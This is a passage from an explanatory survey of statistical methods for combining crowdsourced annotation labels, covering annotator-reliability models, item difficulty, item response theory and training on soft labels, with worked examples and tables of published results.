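All of these models need enough labels from each annotator. Suppose someone gets 80% of their labels right. Even if we knew the correct answers, 100 labels would only narrow our estimate of their accuracy to between about 72% and 88%, and 13 labels would leave a margin of about 22 points either way. The problem is worse for rare labels. If 8% of comments are toxic, an annotator who labels 50 comments will see about four toxic ones, and the top row of their confusion matrix has to be estimated from those four.

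*Partial pooling* reduces the problem by estimating each annotator's accuracy separately but pulling each estimate towards the population average. Suppose annotators average 80% accuracy, and the model gives that average as much weight as 20 labels. A newcomer with four correct labels out of four gets an estimate of (16 + 4) / (20 + 4), or 83%, instead of 100%. A veteran with 380 correct labels out of 400 gets 94%, close to their observed 95%. The model learns both the average and its weight from the data. If annotators differ a lot, it pulls their estimates towards the average less.

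Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) compared six models in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, using the three tasks above and Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players decide, for example, whether a phrase introduces something new or refers back to something already mentioned. The table leaves out two models that include item difficulty. The last column measures how well each model predicted annotations it hadn't seen, and higher (closer to zero) is better.

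| Model | Treatment of annotators | Sentence pairs, accuracy | Phrase Detectives, accuracy | Word meanings, prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | all equal | 90% | 88% | none |
| Pooled | one shared confusion matrix | 89% | 87% | −0.75 |
| Dawid and Skene | separate | 92% | 94% | −1.19 |
| MACE | separate | 93% | 93% | −0.70 |
| Hierarchical Dawid and Skene | partial pooling | 93% | 89% | −0.63 |

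The word-meaning data has only 177 items, and Dawid and Skene's model predicted new annotations there worse than even the model that treats all annotators alike. It had overfitted, meaning it treated chance patterns in a few labels as annotators' habits. Partial pooling prevented this and gave the best score of the five models. But the choice of model made no practical difference to the word-meaning labels, because every model got about 99% of them right.

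On Phrase Detectives, however, partial pooling scored five points lower than the ordinary Dawid and Skene model. Paun and colleagues explain that a few excellent players supplied most of the annotations, while many weaker players supplied the rest. Half the players had labelled 13 items or fewer, and the busiest had labelled 3,395. The hierarchical model assumes one typical level of skill, which suits a fairly uniform workforce but not two distinct groups. Paun and colleagues suggest that a prior with two peaks might work better.

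### Adding a classifier

Dawid and Skene's model uses only the labels, not the text or image, so annotators' labels establishing that one insult is toxic don't help it classify a nearly identical insult. Raykar, Yu and colleagues addressed this in *Learning From Crowds* (2010) by training a classifier and estimating each annotator's reliability at the same time. They worked on detecting cancer in scans, where usually only a biopsy can settle whether a growth is malignant.

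They replaced the overall prevalence with the classifier's probability for each item. In the example of A, B and C, the three labels gave odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "toxic". If the classifier's probability of "toxic", based on the comment's text, is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the two cancel out and the posterior is 50%. Each round of EM then retrains the classifier on the updated probabilities.

Raykar and colleagues tested this on mammograms with biopsy results and five simulated radiologists, three of them little better than chance. They scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one. Joint training reached 0.913, compared with 0.882 for training on majority votes and 0.915 for training on the biopsy results. The simulated errors matched the model's assumptions exactly, so this test favoured joint training. With four real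 radiologists and 75 breast lesions, joint training reached 0.879, compared with 0.828 for majority votes and 0.909 for biopsy results. Joint training improved the classifier in this second test, but its estimated labels were hardly better than the majority vote (0.944 against 0.937).

#### Neural networks

EM is awkward to use with neural networks because every maximisation step involves more training. In *Deep Learning from Crowds*, Rodrigues and Pereira (2017) replaced it with a *crowd layer* on top of the network. The network outputs a probability for each label, and the crowd layer multiplies these by a separate matrix for each annotator to predict what that annotator would say. Training compares the predictions with the labels the annotators gave, and adjusts the network and the matrices together. If one worker often mistakes streets for city centres, their matrix can account for the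 habit, so the network doesn't have to learn it. After training, the user removes the crowd layer and keeps the network.

Rodrigues and Pereira trained networks on 1,000 LabelMe photographs of eight kinds of scene. Each photograph had labels from two or three Mechanical Turk workers, who were right 69% of the time on average. The table gives accuracy on 1,688 other photographs.

| Training labels | Accuracy |
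|---|---|
| Majority vote | 76.7% |
| Dawid and Skene's estimates | 80.8% |
| All workers' labels, using EM | 82.7% |
| All workers' labels, using a crowd layer | 83.2% |
| Gold labels | 90.0% |

The half-point gap between the crowd layer and EM is smaller than the spread between training runs, so the crowd layer's advantage is mostly convenience. Both methods did clearly better than aggregating the labels first, but even the best was seven points short of training on gold labels.

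However, more than one combination of network and matrices can produce the same predictions. If an annotator is right 80% of the time, the network could learn the true labels while the matrix describes an 80% accurate annotator, or the network could learn to copy the annotator's mistakes while the matrix describes a perfect one. *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty on the sum of each matrix's diagonal, which is larger when the matrix describes a more accurate annotator. Among the solutions that fit the labels, training then favours the one with the least reliable annotators.

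Tanno and colleagues proved that this method identifies the true matrices if the model fits the label distributions exactly and the annotators are, on average, more likely to give each label to items in that class than to items in any other class. When simulated annotators did not meet this second condition, accuracy dropped steeply. Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (2023), in *Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels*, later proved that this general kind of training can recover the true classifier and matrices under realistic conditions, including finite data in which annotators skip many items.

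Tanno and colleagues also simulated four different annotators for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. One annotator consistently gave classes the wrong names, and only 45% of the four annotators' labels were correct overall. With one label per image, ordinary training reached 36.0% accuracy and their method reached 77.7%. Without the penalty, their method still reached 76.3%, so nearly all the gain came from giving each annotator a matrix. Again, the simulated errors followed the model's assumptions.

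#### CROWDLAB

Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, proposed a simpler method that needs neither EM nor a special network. It counts an already trained classifier as one more annotator and takes a weighted average of everyone's predictions. An annotator's weight is

w = 1 − (1 − s) / (1 − b)

where s is how often they agree with other annotators and b is how often the most common label is right. If b is 50%, someone who agrees with others 80% of the time gets a weight of 0.6, and someone at 60% gets 0.2. The classifier's weight is similar, but depends on its agreement with majority votes and grows with the average number of labels per item.

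Suppose A has a weight of 0.6, B and C each have a weight of 0.2, and a typical annotator's label matches the majority vote 75% of the time. CROWDLAB then treats A's "toxic" label as a 75% probability that the text is toxic, and B's and C's "not toxic" labels as a 25% probability each. The weighted average is 55%. If a classifier with a weight of 1.2 predicts a 90% probability, the average rises to 74%. CROWDLAB estimates only one number per annotator, which helps when many annotators have given few labels.

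Goh and colleagues tested how well various methods find wrong labels in image data, after keeping mostly the least accurate annotators. Among the 100 majority-vote labels that CROWDLAB rated least trustworthy, errors were 17.8 times as common as in the dataset overall. The figure was 13.3 for Dawid and Skene's model and 6.3 for simple agreement. But the classifier's own probabilities, without any annotator weights, did slightly better than CROWDLAB, at 19.2. CROWDLAB did best when they looked at only the 10 lowest-rated labels or at the 300 lowest-rated.

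Adding the classifier's predictions to Dawid and Skene's model as another annotator lowered the model's figure from 13.3 to 8.6. Goh and colleagues think such a combination does worse because it ignores how confident the classifier is. Another likely reason is that the classifier had learned from majority votes and so repeated some of the crowd's mistakes, while the model treated its errors as independent of the crowd's.

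### When annotators make the same mistakes

Agreement is informative because we assume that annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose C stops reading the comments and copies B. B and C now agree 100% of the time, and A still agrees with each of them 58% of the time. If we repeat the earlier algebra, B and C come out as 100% accurate and A as 58% accurate, although A is really right 90% of the time and the others 60%. These estimates fit the data exactly, so collecting more comments wouldn't expose the mistake.

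This can happen even when annotators don't cheat. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project in which annotators marked names in text and tended to miss the same hard-to-spot ones. The effect would be similar if annotators misread a guideline in the same way, or if a photograph misled them all, like the LabelMe street that all its annotators called "inside city". Reweighting those annotators can't recover "street" because none of them chose it, though a classifier trained on other photographs might.

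Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption isn't strictly true even for radiologists, because nearly all of them spot an advanced cancer. They also assume that a radiologist's error rate is the same for every scan, though some radiologists are especially good at finding particular kinds of growth. Tanno and colleagues likewise assume that an annotator's error rate is the same for every image, and call this limiting because most disagreement arises in difficult cases.

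Crowd layers depend less on independence. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of these methods, notes that their training objective doesn't require it, since the objective scores each annotator's predictions separately instead of multiplying the annotators' probabilities together. This helps if B and C make the same mistakes but are a small part of a more accurate crowd, but not if most annotators confuse the same two classes, because they then fail Tanno and colleagues' condition.

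### When dissent counts as error

The assumption that each item has one true label causes a different problem. Suppose ten careful annotators label 100 comments. They all agree that 40 are toxic and 40 are not. The other 20 quote someone else's insult to criticise it. Seven annotators think such comments are fine, while three think that repeating the insult is toxic. All ten apply their own standard without error.

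Dawid and Skene's model initially gives these 20 comments a 30% probability of being "toxic". After one round of EM, the probability is below 0.01%. The model estimates that the seven annotators make no errors and that the other three mislabel a third of all non-toxic comments. The opposite solution, in which the seven are wrong, has a lower likelihood because it requires more people to be wrong. The model therefore treats a 7 to 3 split over standards as a question of fact and becomes nearly certain of the answer.

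MACE's best fit is even less favourable to the three annotators. It has them guessing on a third of the comments and choosing "toxic" whenever they guess, so the model treats them as spammers part of the time. Xu and Jurgens point out that latent-truth models in general attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators and not to ambiguous items. Tanno and colleagues likewise say that their assumption of a single truth fails for truly ambiguous images.

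Weighting can leave a minority worse off than a simple vote would. Suppose the three annotators later label a comment toxic because they understand a slur that the others have missed. Their labels now get less weight because of how they labelled the quoted insults, which had nothing to do with understanding slurs. Partial pooling wouldn't help much, because it would pull the model's estimates for the three towards the majority's habits until they had given enough labels to show that they differ.

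Even when a project has a single standard, the model's estimates measure agreement with the standard that prevails among the annotators, which may not be the one the project wanted. If the project's guidelines say that quoted insults aren't toxic, the three annotators have misapplied them and the model is right to discount their labels. But if the guidelines say that quoted insults are toxic, the model gives the same scores, which penalise the only annotators who followed the rules.

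Hovy and colleagues let users supply the correct labels for some items, which improved MACE's accuracy in their tests. For the quoted insults, though, someone would first have to decide which standard is correct. If both are defensible, the model must allow more than one answer, as NUTMEG does by inferring a separate label for each demographic group.

Hovy and colleagues also suggest using the scores to choose who labels the next batch, by inviting trustworthy annotators back and blocking the others. A project that did so here would probably lose the three dissenters, and its later data would show no disagreement about quoted insults.

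## How do models represent items that are hard to label?

Dawid and Skene's model gives an annotator the same error rates on every item. Someone who is 90% accurate would then be as accurate on a sarcastic tweet as on a string of slurs, which is unlikely. *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) added a measure of difficulty for each item, in a model called GLAD ("Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties").

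### Ability times ease

GLAD is a latent-truth model for labels with two options. Each annotator has an ability, α, and each item has an ease, β. Multiplying them gives the log odds that the annotator's label is correct:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α × β

Here p is the probability of a correct label. Log odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and log odds of 4 mean a 98% chance. The ease β is always positive, and the item's difficulty is 1/β. An annotator with an ability of 0 can only guess. One with a negative ability tends to give the wrong label, perhaps because they misread the instructions.

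| | Easy item (β = 2) | Hard item (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Able annotator (α = 2) | 98% | 62% |
| Weak annotator (α = 0.5) | 73% | 53% |

Suppose one annotator with ability 2 calls a comment toxic and two annotators with ability 0.5 call it not toxic. The net score in favour of "toxic" is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the probability of "toxic" is 88% for an easy comment and 56% for a hard one. "Toxic" is the more likely label in both cases because the same ease multiplies all three abilities, so difficulty changes only how certain the label is.

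An item's ease affects the labels indirectly, through the estimates of annotators' ability. Suppose two annotators are each right 80% of the time, one on items with an ease of 2 and the other on harder items with an ease of 0.5. Their estimated abilities are about 0.7 and 2.8. The annotator who had the harder items therefore gets four times the weight, whereas Dawid and Skene's model would weight the two equally.

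### Does modelling difficulty help?

Whitehill and colleagues fitted GLAD with expectation-maximisation and tested it in a simulation where 50 annotators labelled 1,000 images. Half the images were easy, and every annotator labelled them correctly. On the hard half, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD's error rate was 4.5%, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for majority voting.

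Over all images, a good annotator is right 97.5% of the time and a bad one 77%. If a model uses only these averages, about three bad annotators can outweigh a good one. On the hard images, it should take about 18. GLAD can represent this because correct labels on easy images do little to raise its estimate of a bad annotator's ability.

The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25:1, but this is almost certainly backwards. A 25:1 ratio would mean about 48 good annotators and 2 bad ones. With 48 people who are each 95% accurate, majority voting would have made practically no errors. With 2 good annotators and 48 bad ones, it would mislabel about 21% of the hard images, or 10.5% of all images, which is close to the reported 11.2%. A crowd with two experts and 48 near-guessers is an unusually favourable setting for any method that weights annotators.

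In a test with real labels, 20 Mechanical Turk workers gave 3,572 labels to 160 photographs, sorting them into smiles of enjoyment, which involve a muscle around the eyes, and merely social smiles. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78.12% of the photographs and majority voting's on 71.88%, a difference of ten photographs. Labelling every smile social would have scored 63.75%. Whitehill and colleagues did not report a score for Dawid and Skene's model on these photographs, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from modelling difficulty rather than from weighting the annotators.

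Later tests gave mixed results. *Peerannot* (Lefort, Charlier and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on simulated data with five possible labels, and on recordings where volunteers judged whether two clips contained the same bird species. The table gives the share of correct labels.

| Data | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: items are easy or hard | 81.0% | 81.0% | 84.5% |
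| Simulated: each annotator has their own confusion matrix | 77.5% | 89.0% | 77.5% |
| Simulated: groups of annotators share a confusion matrix | 71.0% | 75.5% | 64.5% |
| Bird recordings | 95.4% | 94.6% | 95.0% |

GLAD ranked first only where the simulation included item difficulty. With more than two labels, it assumes an annotator's errors spread evenly across the wrong ones, so it can't learn that someone confuses two particular classes. Lefort and colleagues also found that GLAD's results on real data can depend heavily on the priors. Researchers still use it, though. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image data, uses an adapted version to combine labels from medical crowdworkers.

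### Item response theory

GLAD's abilities and difficulties come from item response theory, a family of statistical models for scoring tests. In the simplest one, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, the log odds of a correct answer are the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. Examiners have an answer key, but Whitehill and colleagues describe GLAD as a version for cases where nobody has one, so the model has to infer the correct answers as well as the abilities and difficulties.

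The Rasch model subtracts an item's difficulty from a person's ability, whereas GLAD multiplies ability by the item's ease. In the Rasch model, a student with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1, but only a 12% chance for one of difficulty 3. In GLAD, anyone with a positive ability has a better than 50% chance of being right, however hard the item is. The Rasch model can therefore represent an item that most people get wrong, such as a photograph of a street that looks like a city centre. However, it can recover the correct label only if some annotators with high estimated ability get the item right.

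#### Discrimination and guessing

Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, combined Dawid and Skene's model with a fuller version of item response theory:

p = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−d(a − b)))

Here a is the annotator's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The annotator has one ability for items whose true label is positive and another for negative items, so the model can represent someone who says "yes" too readily. The discrimination, d, is how sharply the item separates able annotators from weak ones. With no guessing, an annotator whose ability is one point above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance of labelling it correctly when d is 1 and a 95% chance when d is 3. For an annotator one point below, the chances are 27% and 5%. The guessing parameter, g, is the chance of guessing the correct label, and accuracy can't fall below it.

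To find out which parameters were necessary, Han and colleagues fitted 18 versions of the model to the judgements of five dentists, who had looked for early tooth decay in about 4,000 X-rays. They generated new votes from each fitted version and compared the number of positive votes per dentist and per X-ray with the real numbers. The table shows five of the versions. A very small p-value means a version couldn't reproduce the real votes.

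| Item parameters | Abilities per dentist | p-value, votes per dentist | p-value, votes per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Dawid and Skene) | two | 0.462 | below 0.001 |
| Difficulty | one | 0.074 | below 0.001 |
| Difficulty | two | 0.468 | 0.218 |
| Difficulty and discrimination | two | 0.046 | 0.289 |
| Difficulty, discrimination and guessing | two | 0.120 | 0.01 |

Han and colleagues count the last three versions as passing. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the version with difficulty and two abilities passes both checks. The checks support including difficulty and separate abilities for positive and negative items, but not discrimination or guessing. On a second dataset, of sentence pairs, Dawid and Skene's model predicted too many items with a middling number of positive votes, because it cannot represent items that nearly everyone gets right. A model could pass these checks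 and still infer the wrong labels, since they only test whether it reproduces the votes.

Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, reached a similar ranking with a different method. They fitted item response models to six datasets, once with the correct labels and once without, and compared the estimates. Ability matched well on five datasets. Difficulty matched less consistently, discrimination was worse on average, and guessing was the hardest to recover. In four of the datasets, items have only three to six labels on average, very little data for estimating three numbers per item. Item response models produced the best labels on four of the six datasets, but by small margins.

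### Items that are hard for some annotators

None of these models represents which features of an item an annotator looks at. In GLAD, for instance, if one item is harder than another for one annotator, it is harder for everyone of positive ability. *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) instead gives each item several scores, one for each feature that annotators might use. Each annotator has a weight for each feature, which describes what they look for, a noise level, which describes how reliably they see it, and a threshold, which describes how readily they say "yes". The model adds up the weighted scores with some random noise, and the annotator says "yes" if the total exceeds the threshold.

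In one experiment, Welinder and colleagues asked annotators to classify greebles, which are computer-generated figures. One class of greeble tended to be tall and green, the other short and yellowish. They told some annotators to go by height and others to go by colour. Suppose a greeble scores 2 for greenness but only 0.1 for height, with a noise level of 1 and a threshold of 0. An annotator who goes by colour will classify it correctly 98% of the time, and one who goes by height 54% of the time. GLAD would have to give this greeble the same ease value for both groups. Welinder and colleagues' model used only the labels to sort the annotators into two clusters, which matched the instructions they had received.

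The researchers then asked annotators whether each of 240 photographs showed a duck. Of these, 100 showed ducks, 100 showed geese or grebes, and 40 had no clearly visible bird. The annotators fell into roughly three groups: some picked out only the ducks, some also counted grebes as ducks, and some counted geese as well.

The multidimensional model labelled 75.4% of the photographs correctly, compared with 68.3% for majority voting and 60.4% for GLAD. Answering "no duck" every time would have scored 58.3%. GLAD probably did badly because it has no threshold, so it can't represent people who say "duck" too readily. It also did worse than majority voting in simulations where annotators' thresholds varied a lot.

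### Difficulty as a stand-in for ambiguity

Whitehill and colleagues call an item of infinite difficulty "very ambiguous", because even the best annotator has only a 50% chance of labelling it correctly. GLAD still assumes that the item has one correct label. That assumption suits a coin hidden under a cup, which shows either heads or tails, but not the earlier question of whether a place that squeezed in forty thousand people is small, because both answers are defensible.

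The difference matters more as more people label an item. Suppose ten equally able annotators split 6 to 4 in favour of calling a comment toxic. Without priors, GLAD's best fit is infinite difficulty, and the probability of "toxic" is 50%. If 100 such annotators split 60 to 40, the best fit gives each a 60% chance of being right, and the probability of "toxic" rises above 99.9%.

This is reasonable for a difficult item, since many independent observers who are each slightly better than chance will usually be right as a group. For an ambiguous comment, the extra votes should only make us more certain that about 40% of people disagree.

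We can't tell from GLAD's difficulty scores whether an item is merely hard or ambiguous. In Lefort and colleagues' bird recordings, the clip with the highest estimated difficulty had 53 votes, split 29 to 24. That clip is probably just hard, because the two recordings either contain the same species or don't. If the same people split in the same way on a comment, it would get the same score, even though it could be ambiguous. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) applies the Rasch model to hate speech labels and suggests interpreting an item's difficulty as its controversiality. That may be sensible for hate speech, but it is an assumption about the items that can't be established from the model.

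Representing items with more dimensions doesn't remove the problem. In another of Welinder and colleagues' tests, annotators had to pick out the ellipses that were more vertical than horizontal. An ellipse at exactly 45 degrees is neither, but their model still assumes it belongs to one of the two classes.

The assumption also affects the annotators' scores. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that ability estimates could be biased against people who hold valid minority views. Including item difficulty in the model reduces this problem, since dissent on a hard item lowers an annotator's score less than dissent on an easy one, but the model still treats the dissent as a probable mistake.

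### What would a parameter for the task need?

None of these models has a parameter for the instructions or the layout. In the greeble experiment, annotators fell into two groups because of their instructions, but the model represented the difference through the annotators' weights. Some annotators who were supposed to classify by colour got negative weights because ambiguous wording had led them to swap the two classes.

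Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, came closest to modelling the task. They had 11,143 annotators rate 50,070 comments by answering ten questions about each, on matters such as respect, insult, violence and genocide. Their model gives the log odds that an annotator chooses one step of a rating scale over the step below it:

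log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here, θ is the comment's position on a scale from supportive to genocidal speech, and δ is the question's difficulty, which is higher if annotators need a more hateful comment before they agree. The term α is the annotator's severity, and a severe annotator is less willing to call something hateful. The term τ_k is the difficulty of reaching step k.

Suppose the questions allow only yes or no, τ is 0, and a comment with a θ of 1 goes to an annotator with a severity of 0.5. If the question about insults has a difficulty of −1, the annotator has an 82% probability of answering "yes". If the question about violence has a difficulty of 2, the probability is 18%.

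In this model, items have no correct label. Kennedy and colleagues expect two annotators to give different answers if one is more severe, as long as each is consistent. The question's difficulty is also a kind of task parameter, since it measures how the labels change with the question. But it only covers the ten questions in the survey, and doesn't show how different guidelines or a different layout would have changed the answers.

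Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, later applied the model to ratings by nine language models. They found that the language models differed systematically from people in how much question order affected their ratings.

To estimate the effect of a design, researchers need labels for the same items under several designs. If they use only one, its effect is the same constant in every label. Raising that constant by 1 and every annotator's severity by 1 would leave all the predictions unchanged, so no amount of data could separate the design's effect from the annotators' severity.

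Kern and colleagues' tweet dataset, which used five labelling layouts, meets this requirement. Putting the two questions on separate screens instead of one, with hate speech first, raised the share of "offensive" labels by about seven percentage points. A model could include this increase, about 0.29 in log odds, as a term alongside the annotator's severity.

One number per design would not be enough to represent guidelines, however. A rule about quoted insults changes only the labels of comments that quote insults, so the model would need a separate effect for each kind of item, or even for each item. Kern and colleagues collected only three labels per tweet in each layout, which is too few to estimate a layout's effect on a single tweet. To learn whether some people respond to a layout more than others, researchers would also need the same people to label items in several layouts.

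Language models can cheaply label the same items many times under different designs. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven language models label 3,000 tweets under twelve designs, three times each. The median kappa was 0.91 within designs and 0.76 across them. But the models' labels varied more across these designs than human labels did across five versions of a labelling instrument, so they are probably a poor guide to how much a design affects people.

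Xu and Jurgens suggest giving models a representation of the task itself, so they can learn how its framing interacts with annotators and items. They say that combining all three sources of disagreement in one model is still an open problem, partly because so little suitable data exists.

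## What should a model learn when an item has more than one defensible label?

When careful annotators disagree about an item, a latent-truth model still has to favour one label. The alternative is to train a model to predict how annotators split. This is only worthwhile if another group of competent people would split in roughly the same way, so researchers have tested this by having far more than five people label the same item.

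### Does disagreement persist with more annotators?

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 crowdworkers per pair how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. Workers answered on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing workers whose answers rarely resembled anyone else's or who had given too few usable answers, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

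If people disagreed only because of noise, the ratings for a pair should form one cluster around the true answer, perhaps a wide one if the pair is hard. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted each pair's ratings with a single bell curve and then with a mixture that could include several. Most pairs had only one cluster, but for 20% of pairs, the mixture had a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight. It rarely needed a third. The extra curves also tended to help predict ten held-back ratings, so they were not chance patterns. In one pair with a second curve, people disagreed over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

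In a second experiment, raters disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 when they saw two words, 0.41 when they saw two sentences, and 0.56 when they saw a paragraph followed by a sentence. Some of the increase may be due to inattention, because paragraphs take more effort to read. The evidence for separate clusters was no stronger with paragraphs than with sentences.

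*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. About two thirds of the items were SNLI and MultiNLI pairs on which exactly three of the original five annotators had agreed. In one item, the new annotators split 50 to 50 on whether someone gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise is "falling to safety".

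The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. This is about what we should expect from such narrow votes. If 60% of people favour one of two labels, a panel of five will choose the other label 32% of the time. Pairs whose majority label changed make up only 4% to 5% of the full sets, but Nie and colleagues did not relabel the pairs with larger majorities.

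More labels can confirm a lasting split, but they can also reveal a near-consensus, as they did for some items that had split the original annotators. For example, three of the five original annotators accepted that a woman wearing headphones on a bench is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neutral".

### Training on soft labels

Training adjusts a neural network to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly its predicted probabilities fit the target. The usual loss is *cross-entropy*:

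L = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

Here pₖ is the target probability of label k and qₖ is the network's predicted probability. A gold label sets one pₖ to 1 and the others to 0, while a soft label sets each pₖ to label k's share of the votes.

Suppose six of ten annotators label a comment toxic, and the network predicts "toxic" with probability q. The soft-label loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). Its slope is zero when 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. The majority-label loss is −log q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1.

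| Predicted probability of "toxic" | Loss with the soft label | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.01 |

In practice, a network learns from many similar comments at once, so majority labels don't always push its predictions to 1. If 60% of people would call each of these comments toxic, majority votes in panels of five will label about 68% of the comments toxic, and the network will learn to predict about 0.68. With panels of 101, that figure rises to about 98%. Larger panels therefore make soft labels a more accurate estimate of the 60/40 split but move majority labels further from it.

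*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes a general case for soft labels, arguing that a classifier already outputs a distribution, so a gold label is the wrong kind of target when people systematically disagree. The paper attributes benefits such as better-calibrated confidence and less overfitting to training on the correct target. Its argument is strongest when each item has enough votes to estimate the distribution.

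#### Repeating the item

Another method is to show the network the same comment ten times, labelled "toxic" six times and "not toxic" four times. Uma and colleagues trace this approach to work by Sheng and colleagues in 2008. The ten losses add up to ten times the soft-label loss, so the best prediction is still 0.6. But a comment with 50 labels counts ten times as much as one with five, unless the researcher adjusts the weights.

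A less resource-intensive alternative to training on soft labels draws one vote at random for each item on every pass through the data. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows that this has the same expected loss as training on soft labels. The paper also tests cycling through the votes, one per pass. On a set of images with about 50 labels each, both methods matched soft labels when given every vote. With only a few votes per image, training on individual votes worked better, especially where those votes were less representative of the full set.

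#### Predicting the soft label as a second task

Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Black & White*, kept the gold label as the main target. Their network has separate outputs for the gold label and the soft label, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. The outputs share most of the network, so the soft label influences what the network learns about each item.

They tested this on tagging words by part of speech and on judging whether a proposed stem belongs to a word. They also tried three losses for the soft label. Cross-entropy and ordinary Kullback-Leibler divergence differ only by a term the network can't change, so any difference in their results is presumably due to chance. The third, inverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises the network for giving probability to labels that few annotators chose.

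On part-of-speech tagging, the second task raised accuracy from 85.7% to between 86.6% and 86.8%, but by at most half a point on a separate test set. On stems, the inverse loss raised accuracy from 73.6% to 77.1%, but the other two losses lowered F1 by about two points. Fornaciari and colleagues conclude that their method always improves significantly on ordinary training, which is true of accuracy on most of these tests but not of F1 on stems.

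The gains did not depend on giving the network extra information. When Fornaciari and colleagues replaced the gold labels with majority votes from the same annotators, the second task still raised accuracy on all three tests.

### What did soft labels change?

The best-known experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small images whose ten classes include cat, deer and ship. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) paid 2,571 people to label the 10,000 test images and collected about 51 labels per image. They named the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H and trained eight kinds of network on it, once with soft labels and once with gold labels.

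Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images. On images chosen to be unlike the training data, such as zebras that counted as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks also became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

Peterson and colleagues then tested whether other ways of softening the labels worked as well. They tried *mixup*, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and they tried giving every image in a class that class's average soft label. Neither predicted people's labels for new images as well as training on each image's own soft label, though the class averages came closer than *mixup*.

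The results on robustness were weaker than the paper's title suggests. Peterson and colleagues attacked the networks by making small changes to images, designed to cause mistakes. Against a simple one-step attack, soft labels improved accuracy for five of the eight networks, in one case from 24% to 35%, but lowered it for two. A stronger attack that adjusts the image repeatedly cut accuracy to 0% with gold labels and 1% with soft labels, although the soft-label networks were harder to attack.

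CIFAR-10H also consists mostly of items that are difficult rather than ambiguous. As Uma and colleagues point out, a blurry image still shows one particular object. The majority vote matches the gold label for 99% of the images. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people's mistakes contain useful information about which images look alike, but it provides little evidence about items with two defensible labels.

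#### A comparison on six datasets

Uma and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10H and five other datasets. The table gives the trained models' accuracy against gold labels. "Soft labels" are the unadjusted shares of votes each label received. The last column gives results for models trained with Fornaciari and colleagues' second task.

| Dataset | Median labels per item | Majority vote matches gold | Trained on gold labels | Trained on majority votes | Trained on soft labels | Gold labels with soft labels as second task |
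|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 5 | 80% | 89.1% | 78.1% | 79.0% | 90.1% |
| Phrase Detectives | 10 | 90% | none | 90.7% | 90.7% | none |
| Medical relations | 15 | 75% | 84.9% | 75.2% | 75.8% | 85.4% |
| Sentence pairs | 10 | 90% | 61.4% | 60.7% | 60.2% | 61.4% |
| LabelMe photographs | 3 | 77% | 97.2% | 80.2% | 83.5% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10H | 51 | 99% | 65.6% | 65.3% | 66.5% | 62.3% |

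Soft labels beat majority votes by three points on LabelMe and by about one point on parts of speech and CIFAR-10H, but made little difference on the other datasets. Repeating each CIFAR-10H image with its different labels scored higher still, at 68.5%. The second task helped a little on parts of speech and medical relations but lowered the CIFAR-10H score by three points.

Models trained on gold labels scored 9 to 14 points higher than models trained on soft labels on the three datasets where the majority vote matched the gold label least often. A model that learns the crowd's labels will score badly on these datasets because the gold labels reflect different judgements. In LabelMe, many of these differences come from overlapping classes such as "street", "inside city" and "tall building". When Uma and colleagues merged the eight classes into three, agreement between majority votes and gold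 labels rose from 77% to 95%.

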